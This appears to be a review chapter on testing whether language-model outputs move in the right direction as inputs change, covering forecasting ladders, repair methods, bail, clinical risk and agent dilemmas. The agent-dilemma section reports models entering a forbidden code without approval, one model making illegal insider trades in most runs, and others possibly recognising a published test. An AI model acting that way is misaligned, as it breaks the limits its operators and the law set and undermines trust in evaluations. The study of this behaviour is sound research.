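Filbry and colleagues tested both methods on the same ten ForecastBench questions, turning each into a ladder of six thresholds. The topics included Russian control of Donbass, Nvidia's share price, baseball attendance and the reviews of a Spider-Man film. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, none of them among the strongest available at the time. The researchers asked for a single number between 0 and 1 and nothing else. In separate elicitation, each threshold had its own chat. In joint elicitation, the thresholds came one after another in a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers.

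Some of the reversals in separate chats were large:

| Model | Event | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least this share of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 70%: probability 0.60 | 75%: probability 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia closes below this price on any day in 2026 | $150: probability 0.70 | $140: probability 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia closes below this price on any day in 2026 | $140: probability 0.30 | $130: probability 0.60 |

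The second event in each row implies the first, so its probability cannot be higher. The thresholds may have acted as hints about the current situation. Rounding probably contributed too, because all of these answers are multiples of 10%, which makes any reversal at least 10 percentage points.

Filbry and colleagues also tested ten pairs of opposite events and ten pairs of paraphrases. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule failed in most scenarios. In a single chat, failures across all 30 scenarios fell to three (10%) for Gemini and one for Gemma, so Gemini failed at most three of the ten ladders and Gemma at most one.

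Ten ladders are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If a model fails six of ten, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. A model that passes all ten could still have a true failure rate of 26%. The comparison between separate and joint elicitation is more reliable than any single rate, because both methods used the same ladders and the change went the same way for all three models and all three rules.

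Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting picture of the world shared across separate conversations. The results fit this explanation, but the joint test is easy to pass. Every ladder ran from its most likely event to its least likely, so the model only had to avoid giving a higher number than the one before, which it could do without knowing anything about Nvidia. Even if the first answer was far too high or too low, the others could follow it in perfect order. Shuffling the thresholds within the chat would make the test harder and show how much the first answer influences the rest.

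### How a small average can hide many violations

Yuan and colleagues tested a stronger forecaster on far more questions. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026, along with the ladders built around them. The search tool returned only pages from before each question's release and excluded prediction markets. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately, giving a probability and its reasons for and against.

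The mean backward step was 0.0186, less than two percentage points, although more than half of the ladders had violations. Filbry and colleagues count a ladder as a failure if any answer is even slightly higher than an earlier one, but they average the backward step over all steps in all ladders, including ladders without violations.

A ladder of six questions has five steps, so a single wrong-way move of 10 points gives a mean backward step of 0.10/5 = 0.02. If 93% of ladders had one such move and the rest had none, the overall average would be 0.0186. The average would be the same if about 23% of ladders had one wrong-way move of 40 points and the rest had none. Yuan and colleagues don't report the share of ladders with a violation, and it can't be calculated from the average alone.

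Random variation makes high failure rates even more likely. Suppose a model's average answers fall by 5 points from each threshold to the next, as they should, and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each step then has a 24% chance of reversing, and at least three quarters of the ladders will contain a reversal. Yet the mean backward step is only about 0.010. A model whose average answers are correctly ordered can therefore fail most ladders on the strict count while its average violation looks negligible.

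The failure rate matters to someone who bets on two thresholds, or explains them to a client, because they will run into individual reversals. The average size of the reversals is a better guide to how far the forecasts need to move.

### What a repair does to accuracy

A repair should make forecasts consistent without making them less accurate, so testing one requires a measure of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. For forecasts p₁, …, pₙ and outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, it is

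(1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 0.50 scores 0.25. GPT-5.1 scored 0.1517 before any repair.

The table shows what each repair did to the mean backward step and the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Repair | Change in mean backward step | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
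| Trained reconciler | −82.5% | −9.3% |
| Averaging ten runs | −53.5% | −6.6% |
| Projection onto consistent values | −100% | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 revises all related forecasts at once | −100% | +4.0% |
| Moving related forecasts towards their average | −23.7% | −0.9% |
| Moving forecasts away from 50% | +5.3% | +1.7% |

The last two rows show a weakness of the mean backward step, which can change even when the order of the forecasts does not. Moving a group of forecasts towards their average by the same proportion preserves their order, unless it makes them all equal. Here it reduced the measured violation by almost a quarter because it brought the numbers closer together. Moving forecasts away from 50% also preserves their order, but it increased the measured violation. Reports of a repair should therefore give both the number and the size of the reversals before and after it.

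Averaging is the simplest fix that improved both measures, but it does not remove systematic errors. When exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 1. Averaging reduced the squared gap between the total and 1 by only 21%, so most of that error was probably systematic. Averaging also takes ten times as much compute per forecast.

### Projection and the election example

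Projection adjusts the forecasts to satisfy all the rules with the smallest total squared change. For a ladder by itself, this is the isotonic regression described earlier. In the election example, projection moves both forecasts, 0.40 for the 1% margin and 0.50 for the 5% margin, to 0.45. One could instead lower the second forecast to 0.40 or raise the first to 0.50.

The best repair depends on the true probabilities. The table gives the total squared error of the two forecasts for the two cases that Yuan and colleagues consider.

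| Forecasts after repair | True values 0.50 and 0.40 | True values 0.40 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.50 (no repair) | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 (projection) | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

In the second case, projection worsens the first forecast, which was exactly right, but improves the second by more, so the total error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. Projection can make an individual forecast worse, but it cannot increase the total squared error of the group, provided that the rules are correct. This is because any weighted average of two consistent sets of forecasts is also consistent, so the consistent sets form a convex set. Moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest point of a convex set brings them closer to every point in it, including the true probabilities.

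Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can reduce accuracy, and it can for single forecasts, but it improved the Brier score by 2.8% in their experiment. The gain was modest, perhaps partly because they scored only the original question in each group, not the whole ladder.

Projection also doesn't identify the more reliable forecast. In the second case, the 1% forecast was right, so lowering the 5% forecast to 0.40 would have been much better than splitting the difference, but no one could have known that from the two numbers alone.

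### Reading the reasoning

The reasons behind the forecasts may help a reader correct them. In the illustration by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 bases its forecast for the 1% margin on how the party chooses its candidate and holds its coalition together, and its forecast for the 5% margin on the economy and the general election polls. Both sets of facts matter to both questions, but each forecast uses only one. Someone who reads both explanations can combine the evidence and revise both numbers. They may also notice that one forecast depends on an outdated poll or a misreading of the question, and give it less weight.

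Yuan and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to do this. Its prompt contains a group of related questions, seven on average: the original, its negation, the rest of the ladder and sometimes a full set of alternative outcomes. The prompt also includes GPT-5.1's probability and reasoning for each question. The model then answers yes or no to one of the questions. The new forecast is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers repeat this for every question in the group.

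Reading a forecast from the model's internal probabilities also avoids the rounding in written numbers. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* used a similar method with GPT-4o, replacing the average of five written answers with a weighted average of the five likeliest numbers. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 66% to 76% when the second claim was narrower and from 74% to 83% when it was broader. Each result comes from only 100 pairs, and part of the gain may come from having fewer ties, which counted as failures.

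The training gave roughly equal weight to three goals: accurate forecasts, consistency within the group, and staying close to GPT-5.1's original numbers. The penalty for ladders was the mean backward step, which the researchers also reported as a result. On new questions, the mean backward step fell from 0.0186 to 0.0032 and the Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Three training runs gave similar results. The training questions had all resolved before March 2026 and the test questions appeared from May onwards, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

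To find out what produced these gains, the researchers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Change in mean backward step | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −82.5% | −9.3% |
| No reasoning in the prompt | −79.4% | −2.7% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −37.4% | −9.7% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −49.8% | −8.9% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −2.2% | −5.8% |

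Without the reasoning, the model still put the forecasts in order, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The remaining 2.7% gain is about the same as the gain from projection. This is strong evidence that the reasoning contains information about which forecasts to trust.

The evidence that related questions improve accuracy is much weaker. When the model read ten explanations of the same question instead, the Brier score improved by 8.9%, and the difference from the full method was well within chance. Removing the penalty also left accuracy essentially unchanged. Yuan and colleagues say that all three ingredients are needed to improve both consistency and accuracy, but their results suggest that the accuracy gain comes mostly from the reasoning, and the consistency gain mostly from the related questions and the penalty.

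The reconciler clearly beat plain averaging on consistency, but the difference in Brier score, 9.3% against 6.6%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the test set includes several versions of some questions with different end dates, and the significance test treats them as independent.

The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the researchers had no recorded outcomes for the ones Claude had written, so accuracy on the rest of the ladder is unknown. They could have worked out some of those outcomes, since an event that happens at one threshold has also happened at every easier one. They did work out the outcomes of the negated questions, which follow directly from the originals, and the repair improved the Brier score on those questions by 20%. Before the repair, GPT-5.1 had scored 0.176 on the negated questions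 and 0.152 on the originals, although both concern the same events.

### Consistency without accuracy

A model can satisfy every rule and still forecast badly. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the related questions, its earlier forecasts and an explicit list of rules, and asked for all the revised probabilities in one reply. The revision removed every violation but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. The prompt left out the earlier reasoning, so GPT-5.1 had little information for deciding which numbers to change.

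When untrained GPT-5.1 replaced the trained model, it could read the reasoning and see all the related forecasts, but it revised one question at a time. Accuracy improved by 5.8%, but the violations hardly changed, so seeing the related forecasts is evidently not enough by itself to keep separate answers in order. The two prompts differed in several ways, including whether they stated the rules. But the models in Prophet Arena also kept their answers in order without a list of rules, so writing all the answers in one reply probably matters most.

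In Prophet Arena, models that kept their forecasts in order were not always more accurate. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest ladder score of the 21 models, but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the market prices' 0.187. DeepSeek-R1 had 98.7% of its ladder steps in order, but its Brier score of 0.303 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Yang and colleagues gave both models the same news and market prices, so differences in information cannot explain the contrast.

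Fixing one kind of inconsistency does not necessarily fix another. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and consider both before answering. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on pairs of opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases. They did not try this on their monotonicity questions, which ask for quantities instead of probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested their reconciler on the same three kinds of rule, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to other kinds.

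### Asking once for the whole distribution

The user can divide the possible results into bands, ask the model once for the probability of each band, and add up the probabilities of the bands above any threshold. Violations between thresholds then cannot occur, because the model never gives a separate probability for each threshold.

Take the Spider-Man film, whose ladder asked about review scores of at least 90, 92, 93, 95, 96 and 98%. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

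| Review score | Probability of this band | Probability of at least the band's lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 90–91% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 92% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 93–94% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 96–97% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 98% or more | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each number in the last column is the band's probability plus the probabilities of all the bands below it in the table. Lowering the threshold adds another band, and since no band has a negative probability, the total cannot fall. If the band probabilities don't add up to 1, dividing each by their sum fixes this without changing the order.

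Asking for percentiles instead, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, doesn't give the same guarantee. A model can give a 50th percentile that is higher than its 90th, so the user still has to check the order.

The distribution has to describe the quantity that decides the question. "Will Nvidia close below $140 on any day in 2026?" depends on the lowest closing price of the year, so a distribution of the price on 31 December would not answer it. For deadlines, the bands are periods in which the event might first happen, plus one for "later or never". For a sports record, the user can ask for the expected improvement in each period, require it to be zero or more, and subtract the improvements from the current record.

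Asking for probabilities across all the bands in one request takes less work than ten runs or a trained reconciler, and it is the obvious method to try first for someone who needs forecasts at many thresholds. But it removes the errors that a monotonicity test is supposed to find, so a model with no knowledge of films will pass as easily as a good forecaster. To learn anything from the bands, a tester has to compare them with something else, such as the model's separate answers to the same thresholds or a second request with different bands. For example, the probability of a score of 93% or more should not depend on whether the model has to split that range into two bands or five.

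## Decisions and risk estimates about individual cases

Tests on individual cases rest mostly on soft expectations. Logic determines which way the answers in a forecasting ladder should move, but it doesn't settle whether a court should release a suspect or how likely a patient is to need a ventilator. Some soft expectations are norms that hardly anyone disputes, while others are only regularities in data, so the same kind of violation can be a serious fault in one study and excusable in another.

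### Bail decisions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo advise a judge on bail. Each prompt gave a suspect's sex and age, the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of earlier convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. For each of the 1,560 suspects, they created five slightly worse records and five slightly better ones by changing one or two items, but never the sex or age. A worse record should not make bail more likely.

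For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one answer moved the wrong way. In the detailed results, only three suspects went from refusal to bail when their record got worse, and seven went from bail to refusal when it got better. The other 68 violations involved an undecided answer. The prompt required a yes or a no, but the model sometimes gave an undecided answer, and the researchers counted a change from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record as a violation. The paper's main text describes all 78 cases as refusals that changed once the record got worse, which makes it sound as if all 78 suspects would have been granted bail with a worse record.

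The 5% is the share of suspects for whom the model violated monotonicity at least once, and it had several chances to do so for each suspect. If the model refuses bail on the original record, only the five worse records can expose a violation, because no answer to a better record could be harsher than a refusal. About 7,800 comparisons could therefore have failed. With one violation per affected suspect, the 78 violations would be 1% of those comparisons, and the share would be somewhat higher if some suspects had more than one.

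With the randomness setting at 0.5 instead of zero, the count fell to 21 suspects, with one outright reversal in each direction. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but its size suggests that many of the 78 were borderline cases and that the model had no settled tendency to favour longer records.

Fluri and colleagues found far fewer violations here than in their forecasting tests. They suggest that a model can easily apply a simple rule when there are only a few input features, and that simple rules are mostly consistent even when they are legally wrong. This is plausible, but the yes-or-no answer format probably helped too. Suppose a model estimates a suspect's risk at 0.80, estimates it at 0.74 when the suspect has one more conviction, and refuses bail above 0.50. The estimates are in the wrong order, but the model refuses bail both times, so the test records no violation. In the forecasting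 test, a predicted sprint record that moved the wrong way by a hundredth of a second could count as a violation.

Using few features doesn't guarantee consistency either. The neural network that Christakis and colleagues trained on the same COMPAS data violated 7 of their 12 properties. A better test of the explanation would be to describe the same criminal record briefly and at length, and compare the violation rates.

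### Adding irrelevant details

An experiment on psychiatric risk comes close to that test. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 patients with 15 relevant features each and asked four models for each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added details such as eye colour and favourite season, five at a time, up to a total of 50. For each patient, they measured how far the average of five answers moved from the average without the added details.

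With a neutral prompt, the estimates drifted further as the number of details increased for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, though not clearly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models explained how much each feature contributed to the score, they sometimes added 0.5 to the risk for a driving licence and subtracted 0.5 for speaking two languages.

Panda and colleagues report that the first five details had the largest effect. This is partly because their measure ignores the sign of the change. The difference is zero by definition when no details are added, and chance variation in the answers would almost certainly raise it above zero after the first batch. The later growth is better evidence that the details affect the answers. Some of the supposedly irrelevant details, such as exercise and relationship status, might also matter to a psychiatrist.

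The experiment supports half of Fluri and colleagues' explanation, since longer descriptions do seem to make risk estimates less stable. But it didn't raise or lower any relevant number, so it doesn't show whether the estimates also move in the wrong direction when such a number changes.

### Three dilemmas for AI agents

Libert and colleagues tested decisions in three much more detailed scenarios. In each, a model acts as an agent for a company, reads a scripted history and must decide whether to take a certain action.

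In the first scenario, the agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would start an intervention, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, it provides technical support and has orders to flag customers whose plan doesn't suit them. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already turned down an upgrade as too expensive. In the third, it signs up customers for a financial service. Someone asks what the company does with their data, and the agent can answer directly or send a link to the privacy policy, which is the preferred option in its instructions.

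Each scenario has five levels of escalation:

| Scenario | Action counted | Lowest level | Highest level | Type of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Entering the code | A contained breach | Poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school | Ordered |
| Upgrade | Recommending the sale | An insignificant fee | Half the customer's monthly pension | Numerical |
| Data policy | Answering directly | Name and email address | Financial details and medical records | Ordered |

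Only the price is clearly a number. The other two scales run from less to more serious, but the tester has to change the description to move between levels. In those two tests, a change in the model's answer could therefore come from the higher stakes or from the different wording.

The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways and combined each wording with each level, giving 25 versions. They ran each version 100 times on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. They used another 1,000 runs per model and scenario to check whether the model chose correctly once extra information had resolved the dilemma.

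The models' answers mostly moved in the expected direction as the scenarios escalated. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on M, the monotonicity score that corrects for chance. All nine models scored 1.0 on the chemical spill, which has the clearest moral stakes of the three scenarios. There, every model intervened more often as the damage grew, except those that already intervened nearly every time.

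Varying the price produced the largest changes in the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Most other models also recommended it less often as the price rose, while Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth, which is half the customer's pension.

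This reversal is hard to defend. If the upgrade stays the same, a higher price never makes it a better deal for this customer. The expectation is still not absolute, because a model might take a very high price as a sign of a much better product, but that reading has little support here because the customer has already said that money is the problem.

M tests only part of this expectation because it doesn't account for the overall direction. For the upgrade and the spill, a tester could reasonably use the signed ratio of net to total movement instead.

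The right direction is less clear for the data question. More sensitive data might call for a frank answer, because the customer has more at stake, or for the official policy, because a mistake would do more harm. Llama 3.3 answered directly less often as the data became more sensitive, while the other models tended to do the opposite. This alone is not an error. Its M of 0.57 is stronger evidence of a problem, because it means that direct answers also became more frequent at some steps.

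### What different wordings did

Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact often had as large an effect as raising the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action under one wording of a scenario and almost never under another at the same level, a gap of 99 percentage points. The largest gap was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Kimi K2.6. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap above 50 points, and the largest for the ninth, Mistral Large, was 46.

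Each of these gaps is the largest of 15 for its model (three scenarios at five levels), but they are too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs per wording, if all five wordings had the same true rate near 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 12 points, and the largest of 15 such gaps would be around 20.

Libert and colleagues tested which changes matter by varying one kind of surface detail at a time in an older scenario where an agent can trade on inside information. These details included the names of the company, the manager and the agent's tools. Rewriting the sentences had by far the strongest effect, while most name changes had weak or moderate effects. However, Llama 3.3 70B never made the illegal trade with certain company names, but did so in up to 88.7% of runs in other versions. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused every time,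 perhaps because they had learned to recognise a published test.

Wording also complicates the reassuring result on monotonicity, because M uses rates averaged over all five wordings. An average can rise steadily when none of its parts do. Here is an invented example with two wordings:

| Level | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 35% |
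| 4 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The average would score a perfect 1, yet wording A has one reversal and wording B has two. A company that deploys an agent will usually pick one set of instructions, so it needs to know whether the agent's decisions are in order under that wording, which the 22 good scores don't establish. Because the design combines every wording with every level, testers who copy it can calculate M for each wording separately, though the scores will be noisier with only 100 runs per point.

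The same averaging affects another of the paper's findings. On the data question, six of the nine models had average rates fairly close to 50%, and Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt produces opposite decisions about half the time. That doesn't follow, because the average combines different wordings. A model that always answers directly under two wordings and never under the other three has an average rate of 40%, but it makes the same decision every time it gets the same prompt.

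### Risk in intensive care

Monotonicity tests in medicine can use numbers from real patients. *Vital Trace* (Qu and Färber, 2026) presents a system that reads intensive-care records step by step and predicts which patients will soon need drugs to raise their blood pressure, help with breathing or kidney support. Four agents running on the same language model select relevant medical rules from a hand-written list of 21, estimate the risks, check the estimates against the rules and update a summary of the patient's state.

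To test direction, Qu and Färber improved abnormal readings and checked that the predicted risk fell:

| Problem in the record | Change |
|---|---|
| Average blood pressure below 65 | Set to 75 |
| Lactate rising (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) | Trend set to stable, value capped at 2.0 |
| Creatinine high or rising (a sign of failing kidneys) | Cut by 20%, but not below 0.8, and trend set to stable |
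| Oxygen saturation below 92%, or more than 24 breaths a minute | Set to 95%, or to 20 breaths |

Each check compares only two points, the minimum for a sweep, and some checks change a word such as "rising" along with the number. The checks used records from 1,000 stays in each of two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU.

Single models passed 60% to 71% of the checks, groups of agents that shared the work by exchanging free text passed 73% to 78%, and the full system passed 79% to 85%. For Llama 3.3 70B on MIMIC-IV, the three pass rates were 71.3%, 78.2% and 85.2%.

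The pass rates for single models are unimpressive, since a model whose estimates moved up or down at random would pass half the time. But not every failure is a violation in the sense used here. Qu and Färber count a fall in predicted risk as a success, so an unchanged estimate presumably counted as a failure. A model will often leave its estimate unchanged if it gives rounded probabilities or already puts the risk near zero. The pass rates don't separate these ties from estimates that rose.

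The full system also gave its agents rules, which makes its result less surprising. Under one rule, an average blood pressure below 65 makes the patient less stable and is relevant to the need for blood-pressure drugs, so the rule no longer applies at a pressure of 75. The test therefore shows that the system follows its rules fairly reliably, but much of the knowledge about direction came from the people who wrote them.

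Some of the expected directions are also debatable. A patient's blood pressure may be 75 because drugs are holding it up, and that patient will probably still need the drugs in six hours. If the record mentions them, a model may be right to leave its risk estimate unchanged. Slower breathing can also mean exhaustion, as in the triage example. A clinician would have to read the failed cases to determine how many were errors.

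Predictions that moved in the right direction weren't necessarily accurate. With ClinicalCamel-70B, a medical model, the full system passed 84.4% of the checks on eICU, the best result on that database. But given a random pair of patients, one who later needed support and one who didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the first only about 54% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

### When two wordings disagree about direction

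In the medical test, the tester had to know which way the risk should move. A study of hepatitis C shows how to learn something even when the direction is in doubt. In *Large Language Model-Generated Behavioral Patterns for Epidemiological Modeling*, Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) examined whether language models could supply realistic behaviour for simulations of how the virus spreads among people who inject drugs. They described each of 224 simulated people from an existing model of Chicago twice, once as having had stable housing for at least a year and once as homeless for at least a month, with everything else the same. Three language models then filled in details of each person's life over four weeks, such as the number of injections, overdoses and injection partners.

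Comparing the two housing statuses works like a sweep with two values, although housing status is not a number. The researchers ran the comparison with two wordings that meant the same thing. For each person and each of nine outcomes, they noted whether homelessness raised, lowered or did not change the model's answer, and checked whether both wordings gave the same result.

DeepSeek v3.2 gave the same result under both wordings in 93.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 82.8% and GPT-OSS-120B in 57.3%. For single outcomes, agreement ranged from 32.1%, for overdoses in GPT-OSS-120B, to 100%. If the three possible results were equally likely, two unrelated answers would agree a third of the time, so for overdoses the direction of GPT-OSS-120B's answers under the second wording was almost no help in predicting the direction under the first.

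High agreement can be just as uninformative, because two answers of "no change" counted as agreement. DeepSeek scored 100% on overdoses, but under the original wording it had estimated the same number of overdoses for everyone. Claude's 100% on injecting in public places is more informative, because all three models consistently gave higher estimates of this behaviour for homeless people.

Mao and colleagues also compared the models with published research on 28 relationships. When the models were asked directly which way two things were related, their answers matched the research for 82% to 93% of the relationships. In the behaviour they generated, only 46% to 68% of the relationships had the right direction, or 68% to 82% after leaving out those that couldn't be calculated because an answer never varied. For example, all three models answered that homelessness goes with more frequent injecting,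 yet in GPT-OSS-120B's generated data, the direction of that effect agreed between wordings for only a third of the people. A model can evidently give the right direction when asked and still fail to apply it to a particular person, so a tester can't replace a sweep by asking the model which way the answer should move.

The literature is a weak standard for judging an estimate about any single person. It reports averages over groups, and some estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect in the other direction. Homeless people may also differ from others in ways that the paired descriptions held fixed. If a model's estimate of one person's injections stays the same or falls when that person is described as homeless, the model has not necessarily made a mistake.

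The two prompts describe the same person and the same change. If homelessness raises the answer in one and lowers it in the other, at least one direction is wrong, whatever the true effect of homelessness, so this check doesn't depend on the literature. The disagreement could still be due to chance. Mao and colleagues took one answer per prompt with the randomness set to zero. That setting reduces random variation but may not remove it, as Fluri and colleagues found with their own models. Repeating each prompt a few times would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

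### Directions that models state but nobody tests

The neighbourhood study by Abrar and colleagues is the least like a monotonicity test. They only compared the effect a model stated for each characteristic with the sign of that characteristic's regression coefficient, without changing any inputs.

Gemma-3-27B, the most accurate language model on most of the outcomes, gave nearly every characteristic the same direction across cities and aspects of travel. It treated a larger share of Black residents as lowering mobility in 25 of 28 combinations of city and outcome, with no clear trend in the other three. For the share of Asian residents, the regression sign was negative in 27 of 28 combinations, but the model's direction was positive in all 25 where it had a clear one. The regression sign for the share of Hispanic residents was also mostly negative, while the model's direction was mostly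 positive.

Such fixed assumptions about ethnic groups are worrying in a tool for city planners, and the study is good evidence that the model's answers contain them. However, the prompt encouraged them somewhat by requiring the model to classify each characteristic as either helping or restricting mobility before judging its effect, which favors a single direction for each. It didn't require the model to use the same direction in Atlanta and San Francisco, or for both the length and the variety of trips.

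A mismatch with the regression is weaker evidence of error. The regression estimates the effect of one characteristic with the others held constant, while the model's statements are based on neighbourhoods that differ in many ways at once. Suppose neighbourhoods with more Asian residents also have higher incomes, and richer people travel further. Travel distance could then increase with the share of Asian residents even though the regression coefficient is negative, and a statement from the model that the relationship is positive would match a real pattern.

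It is also unclear whether the model's predictions move in the stated directions. An ordinary sweep could test this by raising the share of Black residents in a description, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the predicted mobility falls. The hepatitis C results are a reason to expect that the predictions will sometimes not match the stated directions.

### Cases that differ in both numbers and words

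Real cases, unlike the prompts in a sweep, also differ in their wording. Nurses describe patients differently, and customers explain their money troubles in their own words. If wording can shift a decision by tens of points, it can outweigh a difference in the numbers, so a model that passes every sweep may still rank real people in the wrong order.

The data-policy scenario gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose an agent answers directly at an average rate of p, whatever the level, and each of two customers happens to get one of the five wordings at random. The chance that it answers the first customer directly but not the second is

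p × (1 − p).

For the six models with average rates near 50%, this product averaged above 0.20 across the levels. If their rates were about the same at every level, more than one pair in five would come out in whichever order a tester considered wrong, even though a flat curve gets a perfect monotonicity score.

For decisions about people, it makes sense to run each sweep in several wordings and report how often the answer moves the wrong way within a wording, how often the direction differs between wordings, and how far the wording alone moves the answer. The last result should be reported alongside the effect of the number itself, because an urgency rating that rises by 10 points between a mild case and a severe one is of little use if rephrasing the prompt moves it by 30.

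These additional checks are most valuable where the expected direction is uncertain. In the bail experiment, almost nobody would defend a model that grants bail because of an extra felony, so we can reject the answer on direction alone. When the number is a blood pressure that drugs may be holding up, or a regression coefficient that depends on which other variables are in the regression, an expert must first judge whether a wrong-way answer is a mistake. But if a model reaches opposite conclusions about whether a change helps from two accurate descriptions of the same patient, a reader can see that something is wrong without any medical knowledge.

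## Answers that move too little or in jumps

A triage model that gives every patient an urgency of 50 passes all five sweeps of the triage test, because a weak inequality allows ties. Adding other consistency rules may not help, because many of them also allow constant answers. Paleka and colleagues check forecasters against ten rules, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of them, including the rule for one event that implies another. One of the three it fails requires the chance of P times the chance of Q given P to equal the chance of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

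Suppose three models rate five patients, each sicker than the last:

| Model | Urgency ratings | Total change | Largest step, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 60 | 25% |
| Nearly flat | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 4 | 25% |
| Sudden | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80 | 60 | 100% |

None of these series falls, so the measures of reversal described earlier detect no problem in any of them. The second model shows *insensitivity*, a small total change despite a large change in the parameter. The third shows high *steepness*, meaning that most of the change happens within a small part of the range. The tester has to measure both total change and steepness, because the gradual model and the sudden one have the same total change.

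When a parameter covers a wide range, a convenient measure of sensitivity is the change in the answer per doubling:

(f(t₂) − f(t₁)) / log₂(t₂/t₁).

Say a model offers loans of 10,000, 11,000, 12,000 and 13,000 dollars at incomes of 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000. Income doubles three times, so the loan grows by 1,000 dollars per doubling. An applicant with eight times the income gets a loan only 30% larger, although the order is perfect. (Doubling makes no sense for a temperature in Celsius or a parameter that can be zero. There the tester can use the change per unit.)

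### What people would pay to save birds

Economists found the same problem, which they call scope insensitivity, in surveys that ask what people would pay for things without a market price. The best-known example is from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which Exxon funded after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl die. Each shopper read that the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

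The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average rose by about $1.20 per doubling from the smallest number of birds to the largest. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys are not accurate enough to set the damages a polluter must pay.

Individual answers varied a great deal, though, and each group had fewer than 300 usable ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in payment between the smallest and largest number of birds runs from about −21 to +37 dollars. This rules out payment anywhere near proportional to the number of birds, but payment could still have risen by nearly half.

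In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) defends contingent valuation, objecting that the bird study was a quick survey in shopping malls and that a few very large answers distorted its averages. With the most extreme answers removed, payments rose significantly with the share of birds saved, by $8.48 per percentage point, though still not at every step. Carson concedes that the study, taken at face value, supports insensitivity, but points to more than 30 other tests with independent samples and argues that careful survey design can generally avoid the problem. *Estimating the Benefits to Florida Households from Avoiding Another Gulf Oil Spill*, a later study of the Deepwater Horizon spill, gives some support to the point about data quality, because a probability-based sample passed the scope test while an opt-in internet sample failed it.

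Extreme answers can even create a reversal. Schkade and Payne gave the bird questionnaire to people who thought aloud as they answered, and the averages were 84, 62 and 122 dollars. When Carson dropped the two highest of the 87 answers, the averages became 54, 62 and 88 dollars, which are in increasing order.

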